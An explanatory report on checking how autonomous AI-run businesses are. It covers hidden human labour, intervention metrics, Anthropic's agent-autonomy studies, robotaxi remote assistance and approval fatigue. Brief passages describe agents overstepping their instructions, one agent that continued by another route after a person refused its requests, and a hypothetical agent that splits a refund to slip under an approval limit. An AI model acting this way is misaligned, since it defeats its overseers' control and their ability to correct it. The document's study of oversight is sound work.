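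His witnesses are former employees, who may want to protect their own reputations. Still, they were in a position to know whether their job was to impersonate a chatbot, and the viral accounts are careless in other ways. iHeart reports that Microsoft invested $455 million, while People Matters' *AI fraud* gives more than $450 million as the total from all investors. iHeart probably attributed that total to Microsoft alone.

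The accusers also treated separate questions as one. iHeart reports that an audit found inflated sales figures, but false accounts would not show who wrote the code. Neither would a large engineering staff, since many software firms openly employ hundreds of developers. To show that Builder.ai hid human labour, someone would have to establish what its clients were buying, because if the contract promised developers assisted by AI, the developers were part of the product. People Matters says that clients and investors believed an AI was doing all the work. This is the claim to check against contracts and sales material, and the number 700 has little bearing on it.

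### Signs visible from outside

**Response times.** Manual work tends to slow down at night and at weekends in the country where the workers live. Nate's customers sometimes waited hours for a task that should have taken seconds. An outsider can test for this by placing the same small order at different hours for a week, using accounts with no link to investors or the press, since Nate's alleged VIP list would have defeated a test from a known address. A daily pattern can also have an innocent cause, because the harness may start the agent only at nine each morning, or a supplier's website may take orders only in business hours. A steady response time does not rule out people either. Presto's contractors worked while the customer waited at the speaker, and shifts that cover a restaurant's opening hours leave no slow period.

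A company whose software runs in Virginia should not slow down because of a public holiday or storm in Manila. A slowdown that coincides with one is stronger evidence of hidden workers than an ordinary delay, because the operator does not choose the date and few other causes fit. Still, demand may rise at the same time. Nate ran a promotion late in 2021 that gave new customers $50 to spend, and The Information reports that orders surged, so an outsider who saw slow service that season could have blamed overload. A storm can also cut off an honest company's customer service or warehouse. The evidence is also weaker once the operator has a second site, as Nate did after it opened the Romanian call centre.

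**Job advertisements.** A business that uses hundreds of people to take orders has to recruit them, and job advertisements may reveal this. Prosecutors say that Nate's contractors were called "purchasing assistants", and an advertisement under that title would have been a good lead. But an advertisement for people to "review AI transactions" could equally describe Amazon's labellers, and it doesn't show how many transactions they handle. Finding no advertisements means little, because an outsourcing firm can recruit under its own name.

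**Contractor spending.** If people do the work, spending on them rises with sales. Investors and lenders can often see this in the accounts, and other outsiders sometimes can when a company is listed. But delivery and customer support costs also grow with sales, and a supplier may bill for hidden workers as software. Anyone reading Presto's accounts for the Hi Auto period would have faced the second problem.

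**Worker testimony.** The people who do the work can describe it directly, as can others who know a company's practices, like the two people whose accounts broke the Nate story. But an honest employee can be wrong about the company as a whole. The SEC alleges that Saniger told engineers not to discuss the state of the AI with other staff, so most of Nate's employees could not see how little of it worked. One of them might have sincerely vouched for the automation. A checker should ask witnesses what they did themselves, in which months and for which customers, and give less weight to their assumptions about other departments. Builder.ai's engineers, for example, knew what code they wrote but may not have known what the sales team had promised.

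These signs are most useful when they come from independent sources. For example, replies that slow down during the night in one time zone and a job advertisement in that same time zone support each other. Ten articles that all rely on one thread on X count as one source.

### A cost check

Suppose an invented shopping service claims that its agent completes 95% of orders and that contractors handle the rest. A contractor costs $10 an hour and needs six minutes to place an order by hand, so a manual order costs $1. If the claim is true, contractors should add about 5 cents to the average order. Suppose too that the agent uses 10 cents' worth of computing on each order it completes. The service's accounts for two months look like this:

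| | January | June | Rise per extra order | Expected rise at 95% automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 20,000 | 50,000 | | |
| Contractors | $22,000 | $46,000 | $0.80 | $0.05 |
| Computing | $3,000 | $3,600 | $0.02 | $0.095 |

The check uses the rise between the two months because each month's total includes some costs that do not depend on sales, such as a supervisor's pay. Orders rose by 30,000 and contractor spending by $24,000, which is 80 cents per extra order, or 16 times what the claim implies. At $1 per manual order, people placed about 80% of the extra orders. The computing bill fits that estimate, since it rose by 2 cents per extra order, enough for the agent to have completed about 20% of them.

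The result depends heavily on the assumption that a manual order takes six minutes. If it takes twelve, each order costs $2, and the same accounts imply that people handled 40% of the extra orders. If it takes three, each order costs 50 cents, and contractor spending rose by more than the cost of handling every extra order manually, so that spending must include something else, perhaps customer support. Anyone can narrow this down by timing a few orders they place by hand.

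Spending on computing is easier to misread than spending on contractors. A company can run software on every order and still rely on people for the result, as Presto did when its software transcribed each customer's speech and a contractor entered the order. A computing bill that grows with sales therefore does not rule out hidden workers. A bill that stays flat as sales grow looks suspicious, but a price cut by the model's developer could also explain it.

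The price customers pay is a poor substitute for the company's accounts. Nate charged $1 per transaction to save shoppers what The Information called a minute or two of data entry. At $10 an hour, $1 pays for six minutes of work, so the fee could have covered a person doing all the typing.

### Why anyone would still hide workers

These companies used people mostly where their software was not good enough. According to the SEC, Nate's engineers told Saniger at various times that they had not yet developed working AI for the app. Agents can now do much of that kind of screen work. The agent in Anthropic's office shop, for instance, was browsing suppliers' websites by late 2025. Presto later offered a "Pure AI" version that passes failed orders straight to the restaurant's staff. Secretly using a call centre for typing and order taking would now often cost more than using software.

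Among the newer cases, Quinn Emanuel lists an April 2026 indictment of officers of a company that claimed to offer AI-driven business automation. The charge concerns statements about the company's finances, not workers being passed off as current AI agents.

Operators still have some motives for hiding labour. Even a good agent makes errors. At 95% automation, the invented service above has 2,500 failed orders in June, and its owner may prefer to have people fix them quietly rather than let customers find out. Agents may also need help with tasks that call for judgment. Anthropic's agents needed people to get them out of trouble with customers long after they could search the web and write a polite email. The strongest motive may be publicity. Nate used automation to serve shoppers cheaply, and they had little reason to care how it worked. But people have often heard of an AI-run business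 only because it is said to run without people, so an operator who admits to daily corrections makes it less interesting.

Hidden labour of this newer kind probably involves few people, perhaps only the founder. The signs that might have caught Nate would then be nearly useless. If the owner of Fennel Prints, the invented poster shop, rewrote half of her agent's emails each evening, she would not send herself an invoice or advertise the job, and a storm overseas would not delay her replies. Her edits would appear only in the shop's own records, if the software kept any.

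## Counting human interventions

If the software at Fennel Prints records the owner's edits, someone still has to turn the record into a number that an outsider can use, by deciding what counts as one intervention and what to divide the total by. Operators usually make both choices themselves, and either choice can make a closely supervised business look almost autonomous.

### What counts as one intervention

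An intervention is a human act during operation that changes what the agent does or what happens next. A usable log records each one on its own line, with the time, the person, the action concerned, the money at stake, the minutes spent and what the person did. It includes answers to the agent's questions. It also includes approvals, even when the person changes nothing, because the action could not have gone ahead without them. Approvals need their own label because they can involve anything from careful thought to a reflexive click.

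The boundary between one intervention and the next is less obvious. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people as each did 20 web tasks alongside an agent. The researchers count any unbroken stretch of human control as one intervention, however many clicks it contains. They define "frequency" as the number of interventions divided by all actions, human and agent, "intensity" as the number of human steps divided by agent steps, and "handback rate" as the share of interventions after which the agent acts again.

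The extra measures matter because of what Guo and colleagues call "Takeover" users, who stepped in rarely and late, and then tended to finish the task themselves. If an agent takes 30 steps and a person takes the last 20, there is one intervention in 50 actions, or 2%, but the intensity is 67% and the handback rate is zero.

The choice of acts to include can change the count even more. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from software developers who had agreed to share them. The developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, a turn being one prompt and the work that follows it. In another 45.7%, they pushed back afterwards by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Counting only interruptions would miss about nine-tenths of these objections. Presto's "non-intervention" rate had the same weakness because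 it left out the contractors who entered the orders.

### One month, several percentages

Suppose that in October the agent at Fennel Prints takes 10,000 actions, such as reading a message, changing a price or placing an order. These include 200 purchases of paper, ink and advertising, worth $20,000. The owner intervenes 60 times, and 50 of these interventions each concern a different purchase. Those 50 purchases are worth $18,000. She spends five hours on the interventions, her brother spends 80 hours printing and packing, and the shop brings in $30,000 in revenue.

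| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per action | 60 ÷ 10,000 | 0.6% |
| Interventions per purchase decision | 50 ÷ 200 | 25% |
| Share of spending that a person reviewed or changed | $18,000 ÷ $20,000 | 90% |
| Purchase interventions per $1,000 spent | 50 ÷ 20 | 2.5 |
| Average time between interventions | 744 hours ÷ 60 | 12.4 hours |
| Human hours per $1,000 of revenue | 85 ÷ 30 | 2.8 |

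The owner could advertise a shop that is 99.4% autonomous, and a critic could answer that she is involved in 90% of the spending. Both calculations would be correct. The results differ so much because she concentrates on large purchases. The 50 she deals with average $360, and the other 150 average about $13.

**Interventions per action** is the weakest of these measures, because the harness largely determines how many actions there are. Setting the agent to check its inbox every minute would add 44,640 actions in October and lower the human share to 0.11%, even though the owner would do as much as before.

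**Interventions per decision** tests the claim that "the AI made the decisions" more directly, but it requires a definition of a decision. An order for twelve kinds of paper could count as one decision or twelve. The simplest safeguard is to set the definition before counting and publish it with the result.

**Interventions per dollar** can mean the number of interventions for each $1,000 spent or the share of the money that they affected. The share is usually a better indication of who controls a budget. Neither covers decisions without a price, such as sending a rude email or dismissing a worker at Andon Market.

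**Time between interventions** is a suitable measure when the claim is that nobody stepped in, but the average doesn't show how the interventions are spaced. If the owner does all her reviewing on Sunday evenings, the agent runs for almost a week without her, yet the average is still 12.4 hours. Reports should give the longest gap and the hours the agent was working alongside the average.

**Human hours per unit of revenue** is the only measure here that includes the brother, who does most of the human work but never intervenes, so it is relevant to whether "the AI did the work". But if the shop doubled its prices and sold just as many posters, the figure would halve without any new automation.

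None of these measures takes account of whether the work succeeded. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) offers two that do, for agents that need human approval when an action might break a security rule. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) defines the human load as the total number of interventions on tasks that the agent completes successfully. The second measure, the task completion rate under at most *k* interventions, is

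TCR@k = tasks completed successfully with no more than k interventions ÷ all tasks.

If Fennel Prints has 300 orders and the agent completes 240 without help, its TCR@0 is 80%. If it completes another 45 with one intervention each, its TCR@1 is 95%. Orders that the agent ruins without consulting anyone don't count as completed, so the operator needs a way to check that each order went right, preferably one that doesn't rely on the agent's own report.

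### Anthropic's study of February 2026

Anthropic can observe far more agents than any shop owner can, because it handles the traffic of every agent that runs on its models through its own service. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two kinds of data from late 2025 and early 2026. One is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single requests by a model to use a tool) from the public interface that other companies use to build agents. The other comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, where the company can follow a session from start to finish. Some of the analyses cover 500,000 sessions.

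For Claude Code, Anthropic timed each turn from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. Claude read each tool call in context and estimated whether a human was involved, what safeguards applied and whether the action was reversible. It also scored risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand, but they checked the classifications against internal data where they could.

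The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that it fell because the user base had doubled and people had returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

Turn length is a poor substitute for time between interventions, because a turn also ends when the agent finishes. A faster model would do the same job in a shorter turn and appear less autonomous. Turn length also differs from the better-known estimates by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which measure how long a person would need for a task, not how long the model works. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds in half its attempts at tasks of nearly five hours.

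Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A count of approvals therefore suggests that experienced users give the agent more freedom, while a count of interruptions suggests the opposite. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop checking every step and watch for trouble instead, but it acknowledges that harder tasks could also explain some of the extra interruptions.

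The agent's own questions were another large source of human involvement. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it asked more often than people interrupted it. In a sample of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 12% were to request missing passwords or access. An operator who counted only interruptions by people would miss all of these stops.

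In the sample of tool calls, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A human appeared to be involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, or about 8,000 in the sample. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, which a shop's agent might send dozens of times a day. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where people can usually undo a change.

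The 73% figure could be too high or too low. Researchers found that the classifier sometimes flagged human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic calls its estimates an upper bound. (A footnote gives that bound as 80%, which is the main text's figure for safeguards of any kind, so one of the labels is probably wrong.) But Anthropic also acknowledges that a customer may have people review the agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see them. The figure is therefore an upper bound only on human involvement visible in the traffic.

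If the agent at Fennel Prints places its orders in a queue and the owner releases them from a separate program, Anthropic's data would not include the owner's approval, and the agent would appear to buy paper by itself. An operator therefore cannot use the model provider's records to prove that nobody reviewed the orders. The operator also cannot use them to prove that the orders were real, since Anthropic could not always distinguish live actions from tests. Anthropic also could not group the sampled calls into sessions, so agents that make many small calls count for more in its data.

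### Later counts

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) counts decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, sorted them into planning (what to do) and execution (how to do it), and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

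In the sessions Anthropic studied, each prompt set off about ten actions by the agent. Counting actions therefore makes the person's part look small, even though people made most of the choices about what to build. The same could be true of a shop where the owner chooses the product range and the agent does everything else. However, the sessions were all interactive. Anthropic excluded agents that run without a user present, which it calls a substantial share of activity, and these are probably the closest to an AI-run business.

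Other sources give longer run times than the February study. Baumann and colleagues found a 99.9th-percentile turn of almost an hour. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses an analytics company's records of Claude Code, reports a 99.9th-percentile session of 94 minutes and a median of one minute. These figures cover different users, so they do not establish a trend. Jellyfish also examined a few of the longest runs. One agent had spent more than three hours waiting for an automated build-and-release process to finish, and another ran a check every ten minutes but produced nothing. An AI-run shop could similarly record many unattended hours overnight while its agent did little work.

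### Disengagement reports

Self-driving cars have the longest record of public counts of this kind. Under rules dating from 2014, companies that test them on California's public roads have had to report each year their mileage and "disengagements", the occasions when a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or other concern. These figures can be used to rank companies by miles per disengagement, but in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) warns that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

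One problem was that the reports left out private roads, other states and simulation, so a company could do its most difficult testing there. They also left out cars operating under a deployment permit, the stage after testing. A company's count could therefore drop because its cars had changed permits.

Companies also had some freedom to decide what to report. Consumer Watchdog, an American campaign group, wrote about the reports from 19 companies for December 2016 to November 2017 and noted that one company might report an event while another left out a nearly identical one. A mile on an empty suburban road also counted the same as a mile through a crowded city centre.

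Chris Urmson, chief executive of the self-driving company Aurora, said that measuring by disengagements creates an "odd incentive", because a test driver may feel pressure not to take over (Claims Journal, 2020). His company had an interest in the matter, and a transport lawyer quoted in the same article considered some of the industry's objections disingenuous because companies were not adequately explaining the circumstances of each disengagement. But the incentive is real, and an owner who advertises an AI-run shop by its low number of interventions likewise has a reason to let a bad order through.

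California has now given up disengagement reports. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for new rules in 2026 says they "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they mixed precautionary and routine takeovers with real failures. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, companies must instead report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, along with miles travelled. A stuck car counts even if its operator would not have called the rescue an intervention. The equivalents for a shop would be wrong charges, late parcels and orders that never arrived.

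A company that kept its definition, roads and drivers the same could still learn something from the figures in its old reports over time, and an AI-run shop could learn from its own figures in the same way. The main limitation of the old reports was that their data could not support comparisons between companies.

### Remote help for robotaxis

Robotaxis that carry passengers have no safety driver, but remote workers help when the software has low confidence in what to do next. In November 2023, after a New York Times report on these workers, Kyle Vogt, chief executive of the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, said its cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time, according to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*. A Cruise spokesperson added that a help session typically occurred every four to five miles and that the company had about one assistant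 for every 15 to 20 cars.

The three figures can all describe the same operation. If 15 to 20 cars each need help 2% to 4% of the time, the person assisting them is busy for between 30% and 80% of a shift. But "2% of the time" suggests that the cars are almost independent, and "every four miles" that most trips across a city would need help. According to Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*, Vogt objected that the rate in the New York Times counted sessions the car had started, many of which it resolved before a person looked. An accurate log would record requests for help separately from help given.

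*Advice, not control* (February 2026), by Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, which drive more than four million miles and provide more than 400,000 rides a week. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, which is at most about 1.8 minutes per ride, or 11 seconds per mile. The assistants spend less time than this helping the cars, because they also wait for requests. These figures exclude mechanics, cleaners and everyone else who keeps the cars running.

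Waymo has about 43 vehicles per assistant, compared with 15 to 20 at Cruise, but this does not show that Waymo's cars need less than half as much help. Waymo's figure covers its whole fleet, presumably including cars that are parked or charging, while Cruise's may cover only cars on the road.

Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often people help their vehicles, per mile or per trip, and what share of those sessions changed the car's driving plan. All seven refused to give a rate, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey). Aurora (2026) replied that the frequency "varies". In a letter published in the same collection, May Mobility said that such numbers "aren't comparable" because the industry has no standard for them. Waymo wrote that it keeps detailed internal figures, that requests per mile have fallen and that the car resolves the vast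 majority of requests before anyone answers. It considers the raw number immaterial to judging its system.

California's experience supports May Mobility's point, but that point is a reason to publish definitions with the numbers. The companies could have reported the number of requests, answers and changes of plan separately, each per mile and per trip. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) lists incomplete denominators as a typical weakness of companies' reports on their own agents.

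Short interventions can have serious effects while adding very little to a log of human minutes. For example, the senator's report cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

### When the number falls

A falling count of interventions is the figure an operator is most likely to publish, and it can have several causes. The number of corrections in a month is roughly

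corrections = tasks × share the agent gets wrong × share of those mistakes that a person notices and fixes.

A better agent or easier work lowers the second term, and less attention lowers the third. Suppose the owner of Fennel Prints corrects 40 mistakes in March and 20 in April, and someone later rechecks the orders she didn't correct.

| | March | April, better agent or easier work | April, less attention |
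|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes the owner corrected | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Mistakes found later | 10 | 5 | 30 |
| All mistakes | 50 | 25 | 50 |

The owner's log would look the same whether the agent made fewer mistakes in April or she missed more of them. Only rechecking the orders can show which happened. A fair sample of orders is enough, and the recheck works best if the checker doesn't know which month each order came from. Refunds and complaints are an easier substitute to collect, but customers don't notice every error. A record of how long the owner spent reviewing would also help.

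The checker has to compare similar tasks to tell whether the agent improved or its work got easier. Suppose that in March the agent got 40 of 400 custom orders wrong and 10 of 1,000 standard orders wrong. In April it got 15 of 150 custom orders wrong and again 10 of 1,000 standard ones. Total mistakes fell from 50 to 25 only because there were fewer custom orders. The agent's error rate stayed at 10% for custom orders and 1% for standard ones.

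Real work does shift in this way. Anthropic's June study found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months. The number of interventions also depends on who gives the instructions. Sessions in which the user seemed expert at the task had about 12 agent actions per prompt, compared with five for novices. An owner who learns to write clearer instructions will therefore intervene less even if the agent stays the same. The business still benefits, but some of the improvement comes from her rather than the agent.

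Data on coding agents show how a second measure can help. Baumann and colleagues found that developers kept 65% of the agent's code in sessions where it wrote virtually everything they committed, compared with 56% in sessions where they shared the writing. They note that the higher figure could reflect better output or less scrutiny. But when they ran a security checker, the code from the agent-written sessions introduced about 3.2 times as many vulnerabilities per line as the shared code. Less scrutiny therefore seems to be at least part of the explanation, though the tasks may also have differed.

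The fall from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session within Anthropic is more encouraging, because the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period. One would not expect that if people had merely stopped paying attention. Still, the intervention figure averages all sessions, while the success figure covers only the hardest tasks, and Claude judged the successes. A breakdown of interventions by difficulty would make the evidence much stronger.

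A randomised comparison is the most reliable way to separate these causes. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that helps coding agents recover from their own misbehaviour. In a live test comparing sessions with and without the system, engineers intervened 4.2% less per session when it was running, and the share of failed tool calls fell from 5.29% to 5.07%. Because both sets of sessions ran over the same period, a general change in the work or in the engineers' habits could not easily explain the difference. Without such a comparison, a busy month or a distracted owner could easily hide or imitate an improvement this small.

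A small shop can run a similar test when it changes models. It can assign each new order at random to the old or new model, hide from the owner which one handled it, and count her corrections to each model's work. With only a few dozen corrections a month, the test may need to run for several months before the difference is clear.

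## Judging whether human approval decides anything

An approval in a log of interventions may reflect twenty minutes of thought or a reflexive click. If the agent has to wait for approval and the person's judgment changes what happens next, the person is making the real decision, and the business is less autonomous than a count of the agent's actions suggests. A person who approves everything from habit is in effect letting the agent decide alone, which makes the business more autonomous than its rules imply.

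### Skyfall AI and its three businesses

Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, runs businesses that depend on human approval. In July 2026 it announced that it would spend up to $1 million on an existing business and install an AI chief executive. It planned to run the company completely autonomously, according to BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* (2026). One of Skyfall's investors wrote in NextView's *Beyond the Next Word* of a company with "almost no one at the wheel".

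On November 9, Skyfall AI launched Steve-001, a harness with a team of AI agents, which now operates three small digital businesses the company bought. Skyfall announced in its press release that it is "running them autonomously", but also that a human owner "still sets the direction and makes business-critical decisions". Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* that the owner instead "approves the decisions that matter most". Someone who approves a decision is responding to a proposal, whereas the person who makes it may have come up with the idea. The owner is presumably someone at Skyfall, since Skyfall bought the businesses.

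The two statements in the release are compatible if "autonomously" refers to daily operations. In that case, the claim depends on which decisions count as business-critical and how closely the owner reviews them. Suleman, Skyfall's chief technology officer, told UNLEASH (2026) that people "should always remain responsible in some capacity", which could describe either a demanding owner or a passive one.

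### How a decision reaches the owner

Steve's policy engine, the part of the harness that enforces permissions, sorts decisions before the agents act on them. Skyfall describes the process roughly as follows.

1. An agent proposes an action in a structured form, such as a refund of a certain amount. The proposal can include a forecast of its effect and a confidence level.
2. The engine compares the proposal with an ordered list of rules. The owner sets some of them, and the system learns others over time. The engine checks the type of decision, the spending involved and the effect on customers.
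3. The matching rule puts the action at one of four levels: run automatically, run and notify, request approval, or block.
4. The engine keeps a record of the matching rule and the required checks with the decision.

In Skyfall's example, an owner lets Steve issue refunds of up to $30 automatically and requires approval for anything larger. A customer due $25 gets the money at once, while one due $45 has to wait for the owner.

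Only the third level, "request approval", makes the agent wait for a person. At the first and fourth levels, people influence the agent only through the rules they wrote earlier. "Run and notify" is harder to classify. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a similar level at which the user has a brief window, perhaps 30 seconds, to cancel the action. Skyfall mentions no such window. Without one, the owner learns of the action only afterward and can at most reverse it. Even with one, an owner who is asleep when the notice arrives is unlikely to cancel the action in time.

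In many systems with ordered rules, only the first matching rule applies, so a generous rule near the top can also keep decisions from reaching the owner. A limit on single refunds may fail to catch an agent that returns $90 in three payments of $30, and an owner who sees only the third payment has little reason to object to it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) deals with this kind of problem, in which permitted steps together produce a forbidden result. In its experiment, giving reviewers the relevant evidence accounted for most of the reduction in unsafe approvals.

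Skyfall says that the system's changes to itself must stay within the owner's permissions, so a learnt rule should not be able to raise the $30 limit. It doesn't explain how the system learns rules or whether a person reviews them. Disputes between Steve's agents go to a coordinating agent. Like the AI "CEO" of Anthropic's office shop, this agent does not count as a human approver.

### What Skyfall's dashboards cover

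Skyfall planned to launch a public dashboard for each business alongside Steve. It said the dashboards would show goals, metrics, agent work, decisions, scheduled jobs and changes to the harness. It did not list any approval figures, such as the number of requests, the share that the owner accepted, edited or rejected, or the response times. A reader could see that Steve changed a price but not whether the owner had thought about it first.

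The dashboards also give each business a pseudonym and withhold identifying details. If people knew which businesses these were, two customers, one owed a $25 refund and the other $45, could compare how long they waited. A reporter could ask suppliers who answers their emails, or ask the previous owner whether he still helps out. Anonymity prevents these checks and stops anyone from comparing the reported revenue with the company's accounts.

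Skyfall has a reasonable case for keeping the businesses anonymous, since customers who know that an agent controls refunds may try to talk it into one, as Anthropic's employees talked an agent into discounts. But Skyfall could publish approval counts without naming the businesses. Its engine already stores the matching rule with every decision, so it should be able to produce a monthly total for each of the four levels easily. It could also let an auditor see the businesses' names in confidence.

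### Measures of a real review

The most detailed proposal for testing approvals comes from banking. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) suggests a standard way for banks to document what an agent may do and how well its controls work. Under this scheme, if a bank says that a person approves every material action, the approval log has to show reviewers taking time over proposals, sometimes editing them and sometimes rejecting them. If reviewers consistently accept by reflex, the agent counts as one tier more autonomous, whatever the software's settings require.

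Four of their measures would suit an AI-run business.

Approval latency is the time between a request and the person's answer. It is better evidence of careless review than of careful review. If a supplier contract takes ten minutes to read and the owner accepts it after four seconds, she hasn't read it, unless she had seen it before. But an answer after nine hours may only mean that she was asleep, so the log should also record how long she had the request open.

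The edit rate is the share of proposals that the person changes before accepting them. Edits are good evidence that someone read the proposal, although correcting a spelling mistake and cutting an order from 1,000 frames to 100 both count as one edit. An edit rate of zero is informative only if the software allows edits. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the minimal approval interface offers only "allow" and "deny", while others let the user change an action's details first.

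The rejection rate is the share of the agent's requests that the person refuses. A low rate can mean that the agent proposes sensible things or that nobody is reading the requests. Checking what happened after each refusal also helps. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee described refusing several requests, after which the agent carried on by another route. If an owner rejects an advertising campaign and the agent buys similar advertising elsewhere the next day, her refusal has had very little effect.

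The fourth measure, testing the reviewer with deliberately faulty proposals, is the most direct. Someone inserts clearly wrong requests among the real ones, such as an order for ten times the usual amount of paper, and the software blocks any that the reviewer approves. The share she catches is an estimate of the share of real errors of that kind she would catch. In a one-person business, an outsider or the software has to plant the errors, because the owner would recognize any she planted herself.

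A small test gives only a rough answer. If the owner catches 18 of 20 faulty proposals, her catch rate is 90%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The frequency of the tests also matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points out that habituation becomes the main risk when violations are rare. A reviewer who sees a planted error every morning will probably stay more alert than one who sees a real error twice a year.

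Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for these measures still need validation in the field. They also list as open questions which patterns in a log indicate careful review and whether such tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real operations. For now, the measures are more reliable for detecting an approval process that is obviously a formality than for confirming a good one.

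Many operators may not have the records. Only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) logged or audited their agents' actions.

### Approval fatigue

By default, the coding agent Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

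The 93% figure alone does not prove fatigue. Most of what a good coding agent proposes is probably fine, so a fully attentive user might accept just as much. Distinguishing considered approval from habit would require a record of which requests people refused and which of the accepted ones later caused trouble.

Other evidence suggests that fatigue is a problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without approval prompts, often because the alternative was answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompts gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it gives permission for whatever the script contains.

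Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, analysed 11,429 reviews from public software projects by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Yet the median time between a submission and its review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5. The researchers think the code spent longer in a queue and received less attention once someone opened it, so a longer delay alone does not show that reviewers were becoming more careful.

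Some of Yu and colleagues' checks make an innocent explanation less likely. The typical size of the submissions did not shrink, and approval rates for code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period. But they had no direct measure of the agents' quality, and the agents received updates during the study. They also treat the drop in comments as a sign of less effort, which seems hasty, since better code gives a reviewer less to comment on. The study supports habituation as a plausible explanation, but planting errors in the code would have tested it much better.

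Anthropic responded to approval fatigue with an "auto mode", in which another model judges the riskier actions in place of the user. In tests it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic considers this a large improvement for people who had turned the approval prompts off, but arguably worse for those who review every action carefully.

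A business that adopts such a system may still record approvals when no person is involved. Anyone checking its log should therefore find out whether a person or software gave each approval.

### Two owners who approve 95%

Ruth and Omar are invented owners of two identical online shops. Each starts with $10,000, and each shop's agent sends its owner 400 requests over a season. Of these, 380 are good and would each earn the shop $100. The other 20 are bad and would each lose it $3,000. Both owners approve 380 requests and reject 20, an approval rate of 95%.

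Ruth reads the requests and rejects the 20 bad ones. Omar rejects 20 at random without reading them, so on average he stops one bad request and 19 good ones.

| | No owner review | Omar, on average | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Good requests that go ahead | 380 | 361 | 380 |
| Bad requests that go ahead | 20 | 19 | 0 |
| Profit or loss | −$22,000 | −$20,900 | $38,000 |
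| Cash at the end | −$12,000 | −$10,900 | $48,000 |
| Difference the owner makes | | $1,100 | $60,000 |

Without Ruth, her shop would have gone bankrupt, so its survival depended on a person even though she agreed with the agent 95% of the time. Omar's shop goes bankrupt with or without him. He has less than a 1 in 300 chance of saving it, because he would have to reject at least five bad requests by luck. His shop requires human approval for every request, but its results are almost the same as if the agent ran it alone.

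Ruth and Omar have the same approval, rejection and edit rates. Their latency could match too, if Omar leaves each request open for a few minutes while he does something else. They differ in which requests they reject. Ruth rejects all of the bad requests and none of the good ones, while Omar rejects 5% of each. A third owner who rejected everything would also catch every bad request, but would block all the good ones and earn nothing. A test that includes bad requests therefore has to report the share of good requests the reviewer rejected as well as the share of bad ones.

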